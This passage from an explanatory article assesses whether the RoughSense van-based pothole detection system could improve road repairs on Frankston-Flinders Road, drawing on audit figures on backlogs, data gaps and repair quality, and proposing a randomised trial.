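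According to Koenig, Williams also said that members had reported 112,000 tyre punctures in the past year. Nails and kerbs also cause punctures, so the total doesn't show how many potholes caused. RACV patrols already attend many of these breakdowns. If patrol drivers recorded the likely cause and place of each puncture, engineers could check whether punctures were more common near the defect sites that RoughSense had found.

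To study crashes, the department could start with its reports on fatal crashes, which examine whether road conditions contributed. Measuring the effect of repairs would be harder, because crews tend to repair a site after a year with many crashes, and the number would often fall the next year by chance, even without repairs. A fair study would compare repaired sites with similar sites that had not yet been repaired.

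### If money and crews are the real limit

Anthony Marsh, the state MP for Nepean, on the peninsula, runs a website where drivers can report potholes. He calls the site "unashamedly political" and doubts that reporting is the main problem. "The government knows the potholes are there, it's about fixing them," he told Borthwick.

VAGO's figures support this objection. Contractors' records showed about 20,000 more defects found than repaired in January 2025, and about 45,000 more by June 2026. Contractors were finding roughly 8,500 defects a month and repairing about 7,000. The 300 defects that RoughSense logged in two months are less than 1% of the June 2026 backlog, and some may already be in it. Unless contractors repair more defects, new detections would only add to the backlog.

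But the department's information also has serious gaps. In one part of Melbourne, its staff sent contractors 118 notices about road hazards, and 55% of these were for hazards the contractors had missed. In one regional area, 21% of the 1,632 defect records staff checked had incorrect measurements. Western Australia's auditor general found a similar problem on council roads, where a lack of condition data undermines maintenance planning, according to WAFarmers' *Auditor General report finds serious issues in Maintaining Regional Local Roads*.

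Better information could help crews repair more of the most serious defects on a fixed budget, but data on severity and growth matter more than the number of detections. In an invented example, a crew can repair 100 of 400 known defects this month, and 20 of the 400 will soon become dangerous. If the crew chose at random, it would repair about 5 of those 20. If a good ranking put 14 of them in the first 100, the crew would repair 14 for roughly the same money. But if a new system added 300 minor cracks and no ranking, a crew choosing at random would repair only about 3 of the 20. Real crews don't choose at random, so the gain from ranking would be smaller than in this example.

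The van could also check repairs. About one in eight of the routine jobs that the department inspected between July 2024 and December 2025 was defective and needed redoing. The department has no process for tracking whether contractors redo such work properly or on time. A van that passes the same patch every few days could show whether the patch is holding, which would be easier than predicting which cracks will become potholes.

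For now, the evidence supports a modest benefit on Frankston-Flinders Road. RoughSense could allow a response to a deep pothole up to a week earlier, and it could find hazards that contractors miss. Earlier crack sealing would require a change in the department's spending, because its current rules set no deadline for repairing cracks.

RMIT and the department could measure the effect on repairs directly. They would report any dangerous sites at once and leave them out of the test. They would then report a random half of the remaining sites to contractors and compare how soon crews repaired each half. If each half had 150 sites and crews repaired 45 of the unreported ones within three months, they would have to repair about 62 of the reported ones in that time for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.
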